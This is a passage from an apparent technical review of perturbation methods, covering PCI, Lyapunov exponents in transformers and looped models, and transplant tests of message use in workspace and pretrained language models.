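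They tested this on EEG from 15 volunteers, five for each of the same three drugs. In every volunteer, at least one of four resting measures separated waking from anaesthesia perfectly. This standard is lenient, because the successful measure can differ between people, whereas a doctor would have to choose one beforehand. The best measure, which tracks how much the correlations between regions change, separated all the propofol and xenon cases. The Lempel-Ziv score of the resting EEG failed to separate two of the five xenon cases. Results for ketamine were inconsistent, and in one volunteer the correlation measure was higher under the drug than in waking. Separating ketamine from waking is the wrong goal for a measure of consciousness anyway, because the ketamine volunteers had been dreaming.

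Casali and colleagues also object in principle to resting measures, arguing that spontaneous signals mix the effects brain areas have on one another with noise, muscle activity and common inputs, any of which can look complex. Averaging over many pulses removes most of these other sources, so PCI mainly reflects activity that the pulse caused.

In *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index*, Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues report that resting EEG measures and PCI can give conflicting results in minimally conscious people, and conclude that stimulation can compensate for misleading resting activity. In Moscow, Sinitsyn and colleagues found two minimally conscious patients with severely abnormal resting EEG but a PCI above the cut-off. Injury can distort the resting EEG in ways that anaesthesia in a healthy brain does not, so good results in anaesthetised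 volunteers don't show whether a resting measure would work for the patients who need it.

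## Disturbing recurrent networks and text-generating loops

The most direct attempt to apply PCI to artificial networks gave the opposite of the expected ranking. In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) trained small software agents with and without a workspace, disturbed them with a pulse of noise and measured how compressible their subsequent activity was. The agent with the workspace had by far the lowest score.

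### A PCI for agents in a grid world

The agents move around a simulated room of 5 by 5 squares for up to 32 steps. Early on, each agent sees two cues, a colour and a type of object. It has to remember both while it moves, then report the colour at one signal and the object at a later one. Phua trained the agents to imitate a hand-written program that always acts correctly.

The simplest agent is feedforward and has no memory, so it chooses each action from its current observation alone. A second agent is recurrent, with a state of 64 numbers that it updates at every step. A third has a workspace of four slots, each holding 16 numbers. New content goes into the first empty slot, and the part of the network that chooses the action reads all four. This workspace has the limited capacity and broadcast described by global workspace theory, but it lacks selection because nothing competes for the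 slots.

To compute the score, Phua injects a pulse of noise into the workspace, records the workspace's states over the following steps, converts them to ones and zeros, and compresses them with a Lempel-Ziv method. Each result is an average over 20 separately trained copies of the agent.

| Agent | Memory between steps | Score (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | none | 0.84 ± 0.18 |
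| Recurrent | state of 64 numbers | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| Workspace | four slots of 16 numbers | 0.33 ± 0.02 |

If PCI tracked integration in any system whatever, the workspace agent should have come first, because its decisions all depend on one shared channel.

### What the score measured

Phua describes adding noise to a workspace and recording the workspace's states, but two of the three agents have no workspace. Phua does not specify what the pulse disturbed in those two or which values were recorded. For the recurrent agent, the natural choice would be its 64-number state. The feedforward agent has no state that could carry a disturbance from one step to the next, so a pulse can affect later steps only by changing an action, which changes what the agent sees next. Its score of 0.84 probably reflects the changing view of the room more than any lasting effect of the pulse within the network.

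The score also covers the whole trajectory after the pulse, not just the response (the difference from an undisturbed run). Casali and colleagues removed most unrelated brain activity by averaging over many pulses. Without a similar step, activity that would have occurred anyway counts towards the score. The workspace may have scored low simply because its contents rarely change. A slot that holds the same 16 numbers for ten steps compresses very well, with or without a pulse. Phua mentions that the agents seldom write cues to the workspace and that it rarely fills up.

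Phua offers three compatible explanations for the low score. Many units that depend on the same broadcast behave alike, so their joint activity is redundant. The workspace may also pull the network back towards a few states that suit the task, which would cut the response short. Finally, the other two agents may score high because their activity becomes disorganised when they fail.

The agents' performance gives this last explanation some support. In a related experiment, Phua sent the cues only through the workspace. The workspace agent chose the right action in 90.7 per cent of steps, while the feedforward and recurrent agents did so in 16.1 and 15.2 per cent, about what guessing among seven actions would achieve. If the complexity scores come from agents wired in the same way, only one of the three agents being compared could do the task.

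Phua tried to correct for failure by subtracting each agent's score on incorrect trials from its score on correct ones. The corrected score explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in how much accuracy agents lost in unfamiliar conditions, beyond what a measure of broadcast already explained. No experiment tested the three explanations against one another. Phua treats the reversed ranking as a warning about engineered agents, not as evidence against PCI in people, and the data support no stronger conclusion.

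### Removing slots and adding noise

Ablating the workspace gave clearer results. The agent gave both reports correctly in 99.5 per cent of episodes with all four slots, 28.1 per cent with two, and 0 per cent with none. The last result follows from the design, since the cues had no other route to the decision.

The result with two slots is more informative. In five copies of the agent, a simple decoder could read a cue from the internal state about equally well at every capacity above zero. Phua also followed one cue through a series of distractors. The cue entered the workspace at the same strength with two slots as with four, but with two slots the distractors had displaced it by the second step, while with four it lasted through four steps. Removing slots shortened the time the cue lasted without weakening its entry, so a recording made just after the cue appeared would have missed the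 damage.

Phua then left the slots in place and added random noise to their contents after the agent wrote to them but before it read them. The workspace agent's accuracy at the reporting steps fell from 100 to 75 per cent at a noise level of about 0.04, or 4 per cent of the normal variation in the slots. At 0.10, its accuracy was close to chance. This type of agent also had the lowest complexity score, so a low score does not mean that a disturbance has little effect.

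A fourth agent adds a self-model, a small network that reads the workspace, the recurrent state and the intended action, and estimates whether the coming answer will be correct. The agent's accuracy was still above 80 per cent at a noise level of 0.50, the highest Phua tried. It also stayed above 75 per cent at every noise level when Phua switched the self-model off and let the decision depend directly on the workspace. This suggests that the agent's robustness does not depend on the self-model filtering the noise before it reaches the decision.

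Something else about the fourth agent must therefore explain the difference, plausibly its training. This agent had also learned to predict its own errors, which may have led it to store cues in a form that tolerates noise. Phua attributes the robustness to the agent's training and architecture as a whole and does not isolate a cause.

Simpler remedies failed to make the plain workspace agent robust. Its threshold was 0.033 with standard regularisation, which discourages a network from relying on a few units or large weights, and 0.035 when it was trained with noise in the workspace. Passing the workspace's contents through an extra learned layer of 64 numbers gave 0.023. That last comparison used only five copies of each agent, and the self-model agent was less uniformly robust in it. Three of its copies stayed above 75 per cent accuracy throughout, but two fell to that level at a noise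 of about 0.17.

### How to measure growth and decay

The noise test measures damage at the output and leaves open whether the disturbance grew or shrank on its way there. The usual measure of growth is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two nearly identical runs move apart. If d(0) is the distance between the runs just after the kick and d(t) the distance t steps later, then over those t steps the exponent is

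λ = (1/t) × ln(d(t) / d(0))

Suppose a kick of 0.001 has grown to 0.008 after three steps. The exponent is ln(8)/3, or 0.69, so the difference doubles at each step. At that rate, a difference of one millionth grows to 1 in about 20 steps. If the kick had halved at each step, the exponent would be −0.69. A system is chaotic if its exponent is positive while its activity stays within bounds and never settles into a repeating pattern.

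The textbook definition of a Lyapunov exponent takes the limit of an infinitely small perturbation and an infinitely long run. Farid (2026) explains in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* why that limit does not suit the layers of a transformer. There are only between 6 and about 100 layers, and each has its own weights, so the network never repeats the same step. Researchers can still calculate an exponent over the layers, but it describes only that finite sequence, not long-run behaviour.

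### Across the layers of a transformer

Two studies that followed disturbances from layer to layer reached nearly opposite results. In *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) tested a 40-layer Qwen model. They changed one of the 5,120 numbers in one token's residual stream and compared the next layer's output, number by number, with that of an undisturbed run. They counted a number as diverging if it changed by more than the original disturbance. Most numbers converged in shallow layers, but divergence was pronounced in deep layers. They conclude that the model's reasoning arises from a chaotic process.

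The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The published maps cover one short sentence and follow the kick through one layer. Judging each number separately can also hide growth in the whole vector. If all 5,120 numbers change by a fiftieth of the kick's size, each counts as converging, yet the vector has moved about 1.4 times as far as the original kick.

Li and colleagues also set the smallest 5 per cent of activations in each layer to zero, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20 per cent. This shows that the model depends on many small values, but not that differences grow exponentially, because the ablation introduces a new disturbance at every layer.

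Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, measured how far the whole vector moved in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. A small disturbance to one token grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. A second model with 3.8 billion parameters showed the same pattern. In the middle layers, doubling the disturbance doubled the response, so the pattern doesn't depend on one particular size of disturbance. For very small disturbances, the response was no longer proportional, because rounding errors were as large as the response.

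They also identified the components that cause the growth. For each position, attention multiplies the vectors from the positions it can attend to by learned weights, then takes a weighted average of the results. A disturbance changes both the vectors and the averaging weights. Averaging the changed vectors cannot in itself enlarge the change, so any amplification that depends on the current text must come from the shift in the averaging weights. The feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, also enlarge most disturbances. Normalisation, which rescales the vector before each block, counteracts this growth, and the residual stream carries the disturbance forward.

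Part of the disagreement may come from how each group accounts for the size of the residual vector. Li and colleagues found that this vector grows by about 32 per cent per layer in the first ten layers and by 8 per cent per layer after that. A difference can therefore grow in absolute terms while becoming a smaller fraction of the vector. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, observed this in two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, where the residual stream grew much faster than the change caused by a different input. A curve showing how a difference grows across layers is hard to interpret without the size of the undisturbed activity.

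Multiplying the growth rates of individual layers does not give the growth through the whole network. Farid measured these rates in the Pythia language models at different stages of training. As training proceeded, each layer stretched disturbances more, but successive layers stretched them in increasingly different directions. A disturbance that one layer enlarges may therefore come out pointing in a direction that the next layer hardly enlarges.

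### Through generated text

Each token a language model generates becomes part of its input, which gives a disturbance a second path, through the text. Jaca and colleagues generated text with and without a tiny random change to the prompt's vectors, always choosing the most probable token. In about 90 per cent of pairs, the two texts were identical at first, and the difference was visible only in the hidden states, where it sometimes shrank. Eventually one token differed, and the texts quickly diverged.

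This pattern fits the Lyapunov formula badly because the formula assumes steady growth. The distance jumps when two candidate tokens are almost equally probable and the disturbance changes which one is chosen. The size of the jump then depends on how different the two continuations are, so it indicates little about the disturbance. Jaca and colleagues therefore also count how many tokens pass before the texts first differ. Farid lists the exponent over generated tokens among quantities that nobody has yet measured in language models.

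To find out how the disturbance survives while the texts are still identical, Jaca and colleagues limited how many tokens back the model could attend. When each token could attend only to itself, the texts never diverged. With very short windows, they diverged almost at once. With intermediate windows, they stayed identical because the disturbed prompt left the window before it had changed a token, leaving only identical text. With windows long enough to include the prompt, the texts diverged, but later than with very short windows. The disturbance seems to last because the model keeps attending to the stored prompt.

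Jones avoided the jumps by feeding the model the average of all token vectors, weighted by their probabilities, instead of one chosen token. The prompt stayed fixed, and each new average replaced the last one at the same position. The loop therefore applies one rule repeatedly to a continuous state, for which the exponent is well defined.

The effect of one step on a small difference then splits into three factors:

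(1/T) × (spread of the competing token vectors) × (sensitivity of the network)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the model distributes probability over tokens. The spread is large when several dissimilar tokens compete and close to zero when one token dominates. At high temperatures, 1/T is so small that differences shrink. At low temperatures, one token usually dominates, so differences also shrink except near ties. Jones found chaos at temperatures between these extremes, mixed with settings at which the model repeated a fixed phrase. Changing the temperature alone produced chaos in 11 of 14 models. With an added push to the residual stream, chaos also appeared in models with 70 and 72 billion parameters.

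Rounding errors served as a natural perturbation. A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order when it handles a request alongside others, which changes the last digits of the result. In the smallest model, changing only how requests were grouped altered the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 periodic ones. Repeated runs with the same computation layout agreed to the last bit. A comparison between disturbed and undisturbed runs must therefore also use the same grouping for both. In a common low-precision number format, changing the grouping made almost all the runs diverge within two steps, including the periodic ones.

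Chaos in this special loop seems to matter little for ordinary answers. Jones tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 4,000 multiplication problems in its normal mode of writing. The model was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts whose loop was chaotic, but the gap disappeared once Jones adjusted for the problems' difficulty.

In loops where a model's text output becomes its next input, a disturbance can also persist simply because the experimenter has stored it. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) compares two ways of introducing a disturbance. Overwriting replaces the loop's next state with the disturbing text, regardless of how the model responds. Insertion shows the model the text for one round without storing it, and this alone switched the loop's behaviour in 12 to 32 per cent of cases. The paper proposes intermediate designs because the two methods differ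 both in what the model sees and in what the loop keeps.

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer passes its internal state through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. It can continue computing without writing anything, and an experimenter can disturb the state between passes. *Parcae* (2026) writes one pass as

h(t+1) = W₁h(t) + W₂e + R(h(t), e)

Here h is the state, e is the encoded prompt and R is everything non-linear. Feeding e in again at every pass is called input injection. W₁ determines how much of the old state, including any disturbance in it, carries over directly. Some designs leave W₁ unconstrained, and the state can then grow without bound.

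One way to analyse such a loop is to find a fixed point, a state that another pass leaves unchanged. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) shows that the largest absolute value of the eigenvalues near that point determines what happens to a small disturbance. If it is below 1, the disturbance dies out, and if it is above 1, almost every nearby state moves away. Without input injection, however, a stable network settles into a state that does not depend on its input, so a network that recovers completely from a disturbance also retains no information about the prompt.

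*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested untrained 12-layer networks. Input injection made stable fixed points possible with most arrangements of the normalisation steps, but not with the one used in Ouro, a family of looped language models. Without injection, every version was unstable. Where injection stabilises a network, the prompt may be restoring the disturbed state, so an experimenter would have to disturb the injected prompt too to find out whether the state can correct itself.

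Experiments on trained models are recent. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) adds noise to the hidden states of two looped models, Ouro and LoopUS. At each pass, it divides the noisy run's distance from the clean run by the distance at the first pass, so a ratio below 1 means the disturbance has shrunk. Strong noise reduced the similarity between the states at the third and last passes to between 0.81 and 0.91, where 1 means the same geometry.

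A disturbance that is still present when the model answers is not necessarily a fault. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) distinguishes three properties: whether the state stays within bounds, whether it returns to a fixed point after a small disturbance, and whether the model does its task after a set number of passes. One of its trained models gave useful answers without ever reaching a fixed point.

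### Sensitivity without integration

A positive Lyapunov exponent shows that small differences grow somewhere in a system, but not that they travel from one part to another. Network A from the first section has two isolated pairs of units. Multiplying all its weights by 1.5 raises the largest eigenvalue from 0.8 to 1.2 and the exponent from −0.22 to 0.18. A kick to unit 1 then grows by about 20 per cent a step but still never reaches units 3 and 4. Network C, where a kick reaches every unit, has the same exponent as A before and after the same change.

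These linear networks are not chaotic, because their activity grows without limit, but two chaotic systems with no connection between them would also have a positive exponent without being integrated. A negative exponent doesn't rule out integration either. Network B has an exponent of about −0.17, yet a kick to unit 1 reaches all four of its units.

In the loops that Jones studied, chaos depended little on content. Pushing the smallest model's residual stream in a direction derived from sentences about philosophy made 6.8 per cent of the tested settings chaotic, while pushing it in each of three random directions made between 7.6 and 12.5 per cent chaotic. When a single random vector replaced the whole prompt, 8 to 10 per cent of settings were still chaotic, although the model had no meaningful text to combine.

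Sensitivity and responsiveness even moved in opposite directions in recordings from a monkey's brain. Du and Huang (2025), in *Response function as a quantitative measure of consciousness in brain dynamics*, used signals from 128 electrodes on the cortex of one animal while it was awake, under anaesthesia and recovering. For each two-second stretch, they trained a recurrent network with one unit per electrode to reproduce the signals. They then gave every unit the same tiny input and measured how much the average activity had changed 5 and 10 milliseconds later. The response function is that change divided by the size of the input.

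The response was weakest under anaesthesia, stronger during recovery and strongest in waking. The Lyapunov exponent was highest in the anaesthetised cortex, so a higher exponent does not necessarily mean more integration.

The two measures can disagree because the exponent depends on the fastest-growing difference, while the response function averages over all units, so increases in some cancel decreases in others. Du and Huang also cite their earlier theoretical work, in which the response function of random recurrent networks peaks at the border between order and chaos, so a network pushed further into chaos would respond less.

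Du and Huang disturbed the fitted networks, not the monkey's brain, so their results apply to the brain only as far as the networks behave like it. When they started a network from a recorded state and let it run, its activity soon diverged from the recorded signals. They report detailed results for only one animal, and in one of their four analyses the difference between anaesthesia and recovery was not statistically significant. They also applied the input to all 128 units at once, so the response function measures how strongly the whole network reacts and cannot show whether a disturbance in one region reaches another.

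## Swapping the contents of memory and messages between modules

To test whether a module uses a message, an experimenter must predict the module's answer. This is possible for a message transplanted from another run of the same network, but not for a pulse of noise, which has no meaning.

### One question, three possible answers

Suppose two modules each store half of the facts. One module, the source, records who is holding what, and the other, the receiver, records where everyone is. The network correctly answers "Where is the football?", but it fails when an experimenter cuts the channel between the modules.

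He and Wu point out that two opposite computations fit these observations. In recombination, the source sends the name of the person holding the football, and the receiver looks that person up in its own memory. In relay, the source has already computed the location, and the receiver only forwards it. Both can be equally accurate, and both fail when the channel is cut.

They solve this by choosing the transplanted message so that the possible computations lead to different answers. In the run they alter, called the recipient, Jeff is holding the football and Bill is in the hospital. In the run that supplies the message, called the donor, Bill has the football in the kitchen. The table compares this donor with the more usual choice, which changes only who holds the football and so leaves Bill in the hospital.

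| What the receiver does with the message | Answer if the donor has Bill in the kitchen | Answer if the donor has Bill in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | room | room |
| Forwards the donor's finished answer | kitchen | hospital |
| Looks up Bill in its own memory | hospital | hospital |

With the usual donor, relay and recombination both give "hospital", so the transplant shows only that the message had an effect. With the other donor, neither run alone would have given "hospital". He and Wu call it the hybrid answer because it combines the donor's fact about the football with the recipient's fact about Bill. They picked their test cases using only the facts, before seeing any output.

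### A small language model with split memories

He and Wu first ran the test on a language model with 6.9 million parameters, which they built so they could list every route between its modules. Each input describes four objects, four people and four places in sentences such as "Jeff is in the room." One module reads only the records of who holds what, and another only the records of where people are. Two more modules have no memory and only compete for the workspace.

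The model computes each token of its answer in four rounds. In every round, the two reading modules each form queries, which are vectors that select matching records from the module's own memory. All four modules then write a packet, and the workspace mixes the packets into one broadcast:

broadcast = π₁p₁ + π₂p₂ + π₃p₃ + π₄p₄

Here p₁ to p₄ are the packets and π₁ to π₄ are their weights, which the model recomputes each round. The packet weights can add up to less than 1 because some of the weight can go to an empty option. Every module receives the same broadcast, which influences the next round's queries. Nothing reads the packets from the final round, so they are a convenient control.

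The layer that produces words has no direct access to the workspace, so a message can change the answer only through the module that receives it. He and Wu fixed which records each module reads and which module answers each type of question. The model learned everything else, including what to put in a message, from final answers.

### Four tests

He and Wu trained four copies of this model. On new inputs, the copies answered 98 per cent of the questions that needed both memories and 99 per cent of those that needed only one.

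The first test measures how much the models depend on the workspace by setting every broadcast to zero, which goes further than Phua's removal of workspace slots. Accuracy fell by 69 to 78 percentage points on questions that needed both memories, but by at most 2.3 points on the others. Without a broadcast, the receiver has only the question and its own records. The best possible guesses from that information would be right 46 to 53 per cent of the time, but the models were right only 21 to 27 per cent. They therefore depended on the workspace more than the design required.

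In the second test, the transplant, He and Wu replaced the source's third-round packet with the donor's while the model computed the first token of its answer, and let everything else continue. The model gave the hybrid answer in 1,990 of 2,048 cases (97.2 per cent), compared with 0.4 per cent without the transplant, and the donor's answer in 1.0 per cent. Replacing a packet with itself changed no output, and neither did a transplant in the last round. At least 31 of the 58 misses were ordinary mistakes that the model also made when given the hybrid facts as input.

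In the third test, He and Wu examined whether the message changes which record the receiver looks up or feeds directly into the receiver's internal state. They kept the transplant but restored the receiver's last-round queries to their values in the undisturbed run, and the original output returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. They then kept the original broadcast and installed only the queries that the transplant had produced. This reproduced the transplant's output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases.

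Neither intervention would have been enough alone. If the message's effect had required both the new query and the new broadcast, restoring the old query would still have cancelled it, but installing the new query alone would not have produced it.

He and Wu also ruled out the possibility that any disturbed query produces the hybrid answer. They took queries from a run in which a third person, Cara, held the football. Installing these queries made the model answer with Cara's location in 572 of 586 cases, compared with 2 without the intervention. The queries therefore specify which person to look up.

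The fourth test checks whether one message can serve several modules, as global workspace theory requires of a broadcast. In a separate version of the model, one source feeds three receivers that hold information on people's locations, colours and access rights. A single transplanted packet made all three receivers give their own hybrid answers in 84 per cent of 1,024 episodes, against 3 per cent without it. The 84 per cent is close to the most one could expect, since the undisturbed models got all three answers right in only 85 per cent of episodes.

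### Training decides who computes

To check that the transplant test doesn't always indicate recombination, He and Wu built small reference networks whose design fixes where the computation happens. In the relay version, the part that produces the answer receives only the source's packet. In the recombination version, the source sends information about the person and the receiver looks up the answer. All the networks answered every question and depended on their channel. Across 4,096 cases in total, the transplant always gave the donor's answer in the relay networks and the hybrid answer in the recombination networks.

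He and Wu then trained two models that differed only in their training data. In each model, the source could read both memories, so it could have computed the whole answer. For one model, they scrambled the receiver's answer records during training so that only the source could produce the correct answer. That model learned relay, and the other learned recombination. The usual two-answer transplant changed both models' answers to the donor's in all 512 cases, so it could not distinguish the two models.

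Replacing records after training confirmed the difference. In the model trained to relay, the answer followed the source's changed copy in 1,168 of 1,171 trials and never followed the receiver's memory. In the other model, it followed the receiver's memory in every trial.

When He and Wu scrambled the records in only a quarter of the training examples on two-memory questions, four further models still relayed in 428 to 512 of 512 cases. But when they trained eight models without scrambling and let one module read both memories, all eight recombined in about 97 per cent of cases, and neither result could have been predicted from a wiring diagram.

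Another pair of models barely used its broadcast. One module could read all the records, and the output layer could read the workspace directly. The reading module learned to look up one fact after another by itself, so nothing had to pass between modules. Zeroing everything the modules received from the workspace reduced the number of correct answers by 31 out of 2,048, while zeroing what the output layer read from it reduced the number by 405. The output layer was using the workspace as a scratchpad. Ablating the whole workspace would have caused a clear loss, which an experimenter could have mistaken for evidence of communication between modules.

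In the two-route model from the first section, ablation errs in the opposite direction, understating the workspace's effect. He and Wu had zeroed the workspace in half of the training examples, so the model had learned to cope with that ablation. When the broadcast was replaced with one from a random input, the two copies of the model lost 96 and 84 correct answers out of 512, but when it was zeroed they lost only 22 and 6. The transplant shifted 76 and 134 answers to the hybrid, while random noise of the same size shifted 3 and 2.

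| Models | Correct, channel intact | Correct, broadcast zeroed | After a transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four main models | 2,006 of 2,048 | 488 | 1,990 hybrid answers |
| Trained to relay | 511 of 512 | 45 | 511 donor's answers |
| Same design, intact training data | 512 of 512 | 121 | 512 hybrid answers |
| One module reads everything | 2,048 of 2,048 | 2,017 | no change |
| Two routes | 727 of 1,024 | 699 | 210 more answers became hybrid |

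Both routes acted on the same lookup, so restoring the receiver's queries also undid transplants through the second route. The query test therefore shows where the receiver takes in a message, but not which route delivered it.

### Earlier trained workspaces

Researchers had been training networks with workspaces for several years before this. *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (VanRullen and Kanai, 2020) set out a programme for building them but left open how a network should learn to select what enters the workspace. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* uses attention for that selection. It argues that the workspace's limited capacity encourages modules to specialise, and notes that the computation needed for communication grows in proportion to the number of modules, rather than with the square of that number as in pairwise communication.

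Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, trained a controller to add numbers by counting. To add 3 to a digit, the controller loads the digit into the workspace, calls an add-one module three times, and then sends the result to the output. With hand-designed modules, the network answered every test question correctly. With learned modules and images of handwritten digits, it reached 90 per cent accuracy. The network also handled additions outside its training range better than a standard recurrent network and a transformer in all but one condition.

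The number in this network's workspace visibly rises by one at each step, which is better evidence of its role than accuracy alone. But Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen did not swap in a different number during a count to see whether the remaining steps continued from it. According to He and Wu, researchers have generally judged trained workspaces by performance, transfer and ablation, none of which shows what the messages do.

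He and Wu applied their own test to a workspace with separate slots, modelled on the one in *Coordination*. Transplanting a single packet produced 235 hybrid answers out of 512 in one copy of the model and 213 in the other. Transplanting three successive packets produced 432 and 416, about as many as the models got right when they received the hybrid facts as input. The slot model had spread its message over several rounds, so testing only one packet would have underestimated how much the model used the message.

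### From a built model to a pretrained one

He and Wu also tried the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained transformer. The model answers a question about ownership with a name. In a later turn, it receives a table of names and locker codes and has to give the code for the name it gave earlier. He and Wu replaced the fourth-layer residual stream at that name with the one from a donor run. Hybrid answers rose from 12 to 71 of 128, while answers matching the donor's rose from 5 to 11.

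The transplant changed the output in 72 cases. In 70 of them, restoring the original attention pattern in layers 20 to 27 brought back the original output, and installing only the altered pattern reproduced the transplant's output. Random attention patterns passed both checks in 2 of the 72 cases. The transplanted content therefore acted by changing which row of the table the model attended to, much as in the small model.

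The other 56 outputs did not change, probably because the model could still find the owner elsewhere in the text. Removing the stored name lowered accuracy only from 100 to 69 of 128, which supports this explanation.

The small model shows that accuracy, ablation and two-answer transplants can all fail to distinguish relay from recombination, and that a three-answer transplant can distinguish them. It also shows that the same design can learn either. It provides almost no evidence about which is common in large models, because He and Wu chose its memories, routes and training data.

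The Qwen experiment shows that the method works on a pretrained network, but the experimenters already knew which token carried the message and which table the model would use. In most large models, researchers would first have to find the message and the part of the network that uses it. They would also need questions for which they can calculate all three answers, which is much harder in ordinary text than in a world of four people.

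### Pointers and bound facts in larger models

Interpretability researchers had already studied how language models retrieve facts from their prompts by using transplants for which competing hypotheses predict different answers. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) ran models on one prompt and replaced the residual stream in the middle layers with one from a second prompt, which asked a different question about a different text. The models then answered the second prompt's question using the first prompt's text, and they gave that answer more than 80 per cent of the probability shared among the candidate answers.

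The effect of transplanting the state at a single token can depend on the layer. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B stories in which two characters fill containers with different drinks. They copied the state at the last token before the answer from a donor run into a recipient run. In one example, the correct answer was "tea" in the donor's story and "coffee" in the recipient's. Transplants between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which appeared in the recipient's story but was not the correct answer in either run. Transplants after layer 56 made it answer "tea".

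This happens because the model first computes a pointer, here to the first drink mentioned, and only later fetches the word. A transplanted pointer selects the first drink in the recipient's story, but a transplanted word is already the answer from the donor story. An experimenter would have called this relay after testing only the late layers, or recombination after testing only the middle layers.

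A pointer can also contain several kinds of information. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on questions about lists. For example, the recipient's list might be "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea," while in the donor's list Ann comes second and loves pie. When the question is what Ann loves, a transplant from the donor's run could make the model retrieve the second item on the recipient's list (jam), whatever Ann loves there (ale), or pie itself.

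The language models used all three mechanisms, in proportions that depended on the items' position in the list. In lists of 20 items, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20 per cent of the behaviour in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in one model, which had 95 per cent agreement with the language models' output probabilities.

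"Pie" is also the donor's answer, so this transplant alone cannot distinguish a pointer to pie from relay. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a separate experiment to tell the two apart. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of looped transformers, notes that replacing a whole residual state may transfer other properties along with its meaning, such as how far the computation has progressed. A changed answer then shows that something in the state matters, but not which part.

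### Edits to a transformer's cache

The transplants described so far were scored on one question at a time. A stored fact normally helps answer many questions, so an edit may change one answer without changing the others.

Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, studied prompts that contain a rule and a changeable detail. One rule allows cancelling an order only if its status is "pending". When Li changed the status to "shipped" but updated only the cache entries for that word, the model's decision still followed the old status. Updating the entries for everything after the word corrected the decision completely. The model had computed the decision while processing the prompt and stored it at later tokens, often punctuation marks and line breaks.

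To show that these tokens store the conclusion and not a copy of the status, Li kept the status the same and reversed the decision by changing one word of the rule. Transplanting the later cache entries transferred the reversed decision almost perfectly. Entries that stored a false conclusion also overrode the correct status in the prompt.

The final step in these prompts therefore resembles relay, because the model reads out a conclusion it formed earlier. When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote out its reasoning first, updating the status alone was enough to correct the decision. Whether a model uses an edited fact can thus depend on whether the task leads it to read the fact again.

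Mao, Mackey and Lin (2026), in *Contiguity, Not Importance*, compared direct questions with questions that need a second step. They edited the requested value for direct questions, and for two-step questions they edited an alias, which the model then had to look up in an unchanged table further on. They always recomputed the cache entries for the edited words, plus 32 later entries chosen by one of several rules.

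On direct questions, every rule restored at least 98 per cent of the model's preference for the new answer. On two-step questions, recomputing the 32 entries just after the edit restored 94 to 101 per cent, where 100 per cent matches a fully recomputed cache. The best alternative restored 53 per cent in one model and less than 8 per cent in the other two. When Mao and colleagues moved the table 250 tokens further away, even recomputing those 32 entries restored only 1 to 9 per cent. A model can therefore give the new value when asked for it directly but still give answers that follow from the old value on two-step questions.

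Mao and colleagues also replaced the 8 later entries that mattered most with entries from a correct cache, which restored 92 to 97 per cent of the preference. Recomputing the same entries inside the outdated cache restored only 1 to 21 per cent. The transplanted entries carried information from the correct context where the model computed them, while the recomputed entries drew on outdated neighbours. A successful transplant therefore shows that a state is enough to change the answer, but not that the network could have produced that state from its current surroundings.

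Some edits improve one use of a fact and damage another. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models a set of facts and later updates, then asked about both the current and the earlier situation. In one history, a character's creator changes from Mike Mignola, who works for Dark Horse Comics, to Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar. After the update, the answer to "Who employs the creator?" is Pixar, but the answer to the same question about the earlier records is still Dark Horse. The table gives the results for a model with 32 billion parameters.

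| Treatment of the old records | Correct on current questions | Correct on historical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 81.8% | 97.0% |
| Hidden from the question and answer | 83.2% | 82.3% |
| Deleted, with the cache recomputed | 92.8% | 41.3% |

Hiding the old records does not change later cache entries that the model computed while those records were still visible. To confirm that these entries matter, Zhou and colleagues recomputed them at their original positions with the old records hidden. Accuracy on questions about the past fell by 20 to 41 percentage points across three models. Moving the existing entries to new positions without recomputing them changed this accuracy by about one point at most. The later entries therefore carried relations that helped the model answer questions about the past and sometimes interfered with questions about the present.

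Even one current answer can depend on part of an outdated record. When one record gave a duration of 12 hours and a later one said "18; use the earlier unit", hiding the first record made all eight models prefer the new value more strongly. But six of them gave fewer complete answers, because they left out the unit, gave a wrong one or failed to stop writing. Hiding only the old number preserved all 60 answers in every model. Zhou and colleagues would have missed the damage from hiding the whole record if they had measured only the preference between old and new values.

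### Edits to a recurrent state

State-space models such as Mamba carry information forward in a recurrent state that they update at every token. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, looked for concepts in this state and then tried to replace them. They used directions that, on average, make a model more likely to produce a particular word. In one example, Mamba-2 had to infer Seattle from a mention of the Space Needle. Seattle stayed readable in the recurrent state while the model processed the rest of the question, but it temporarily became unreadable in the residual stream.

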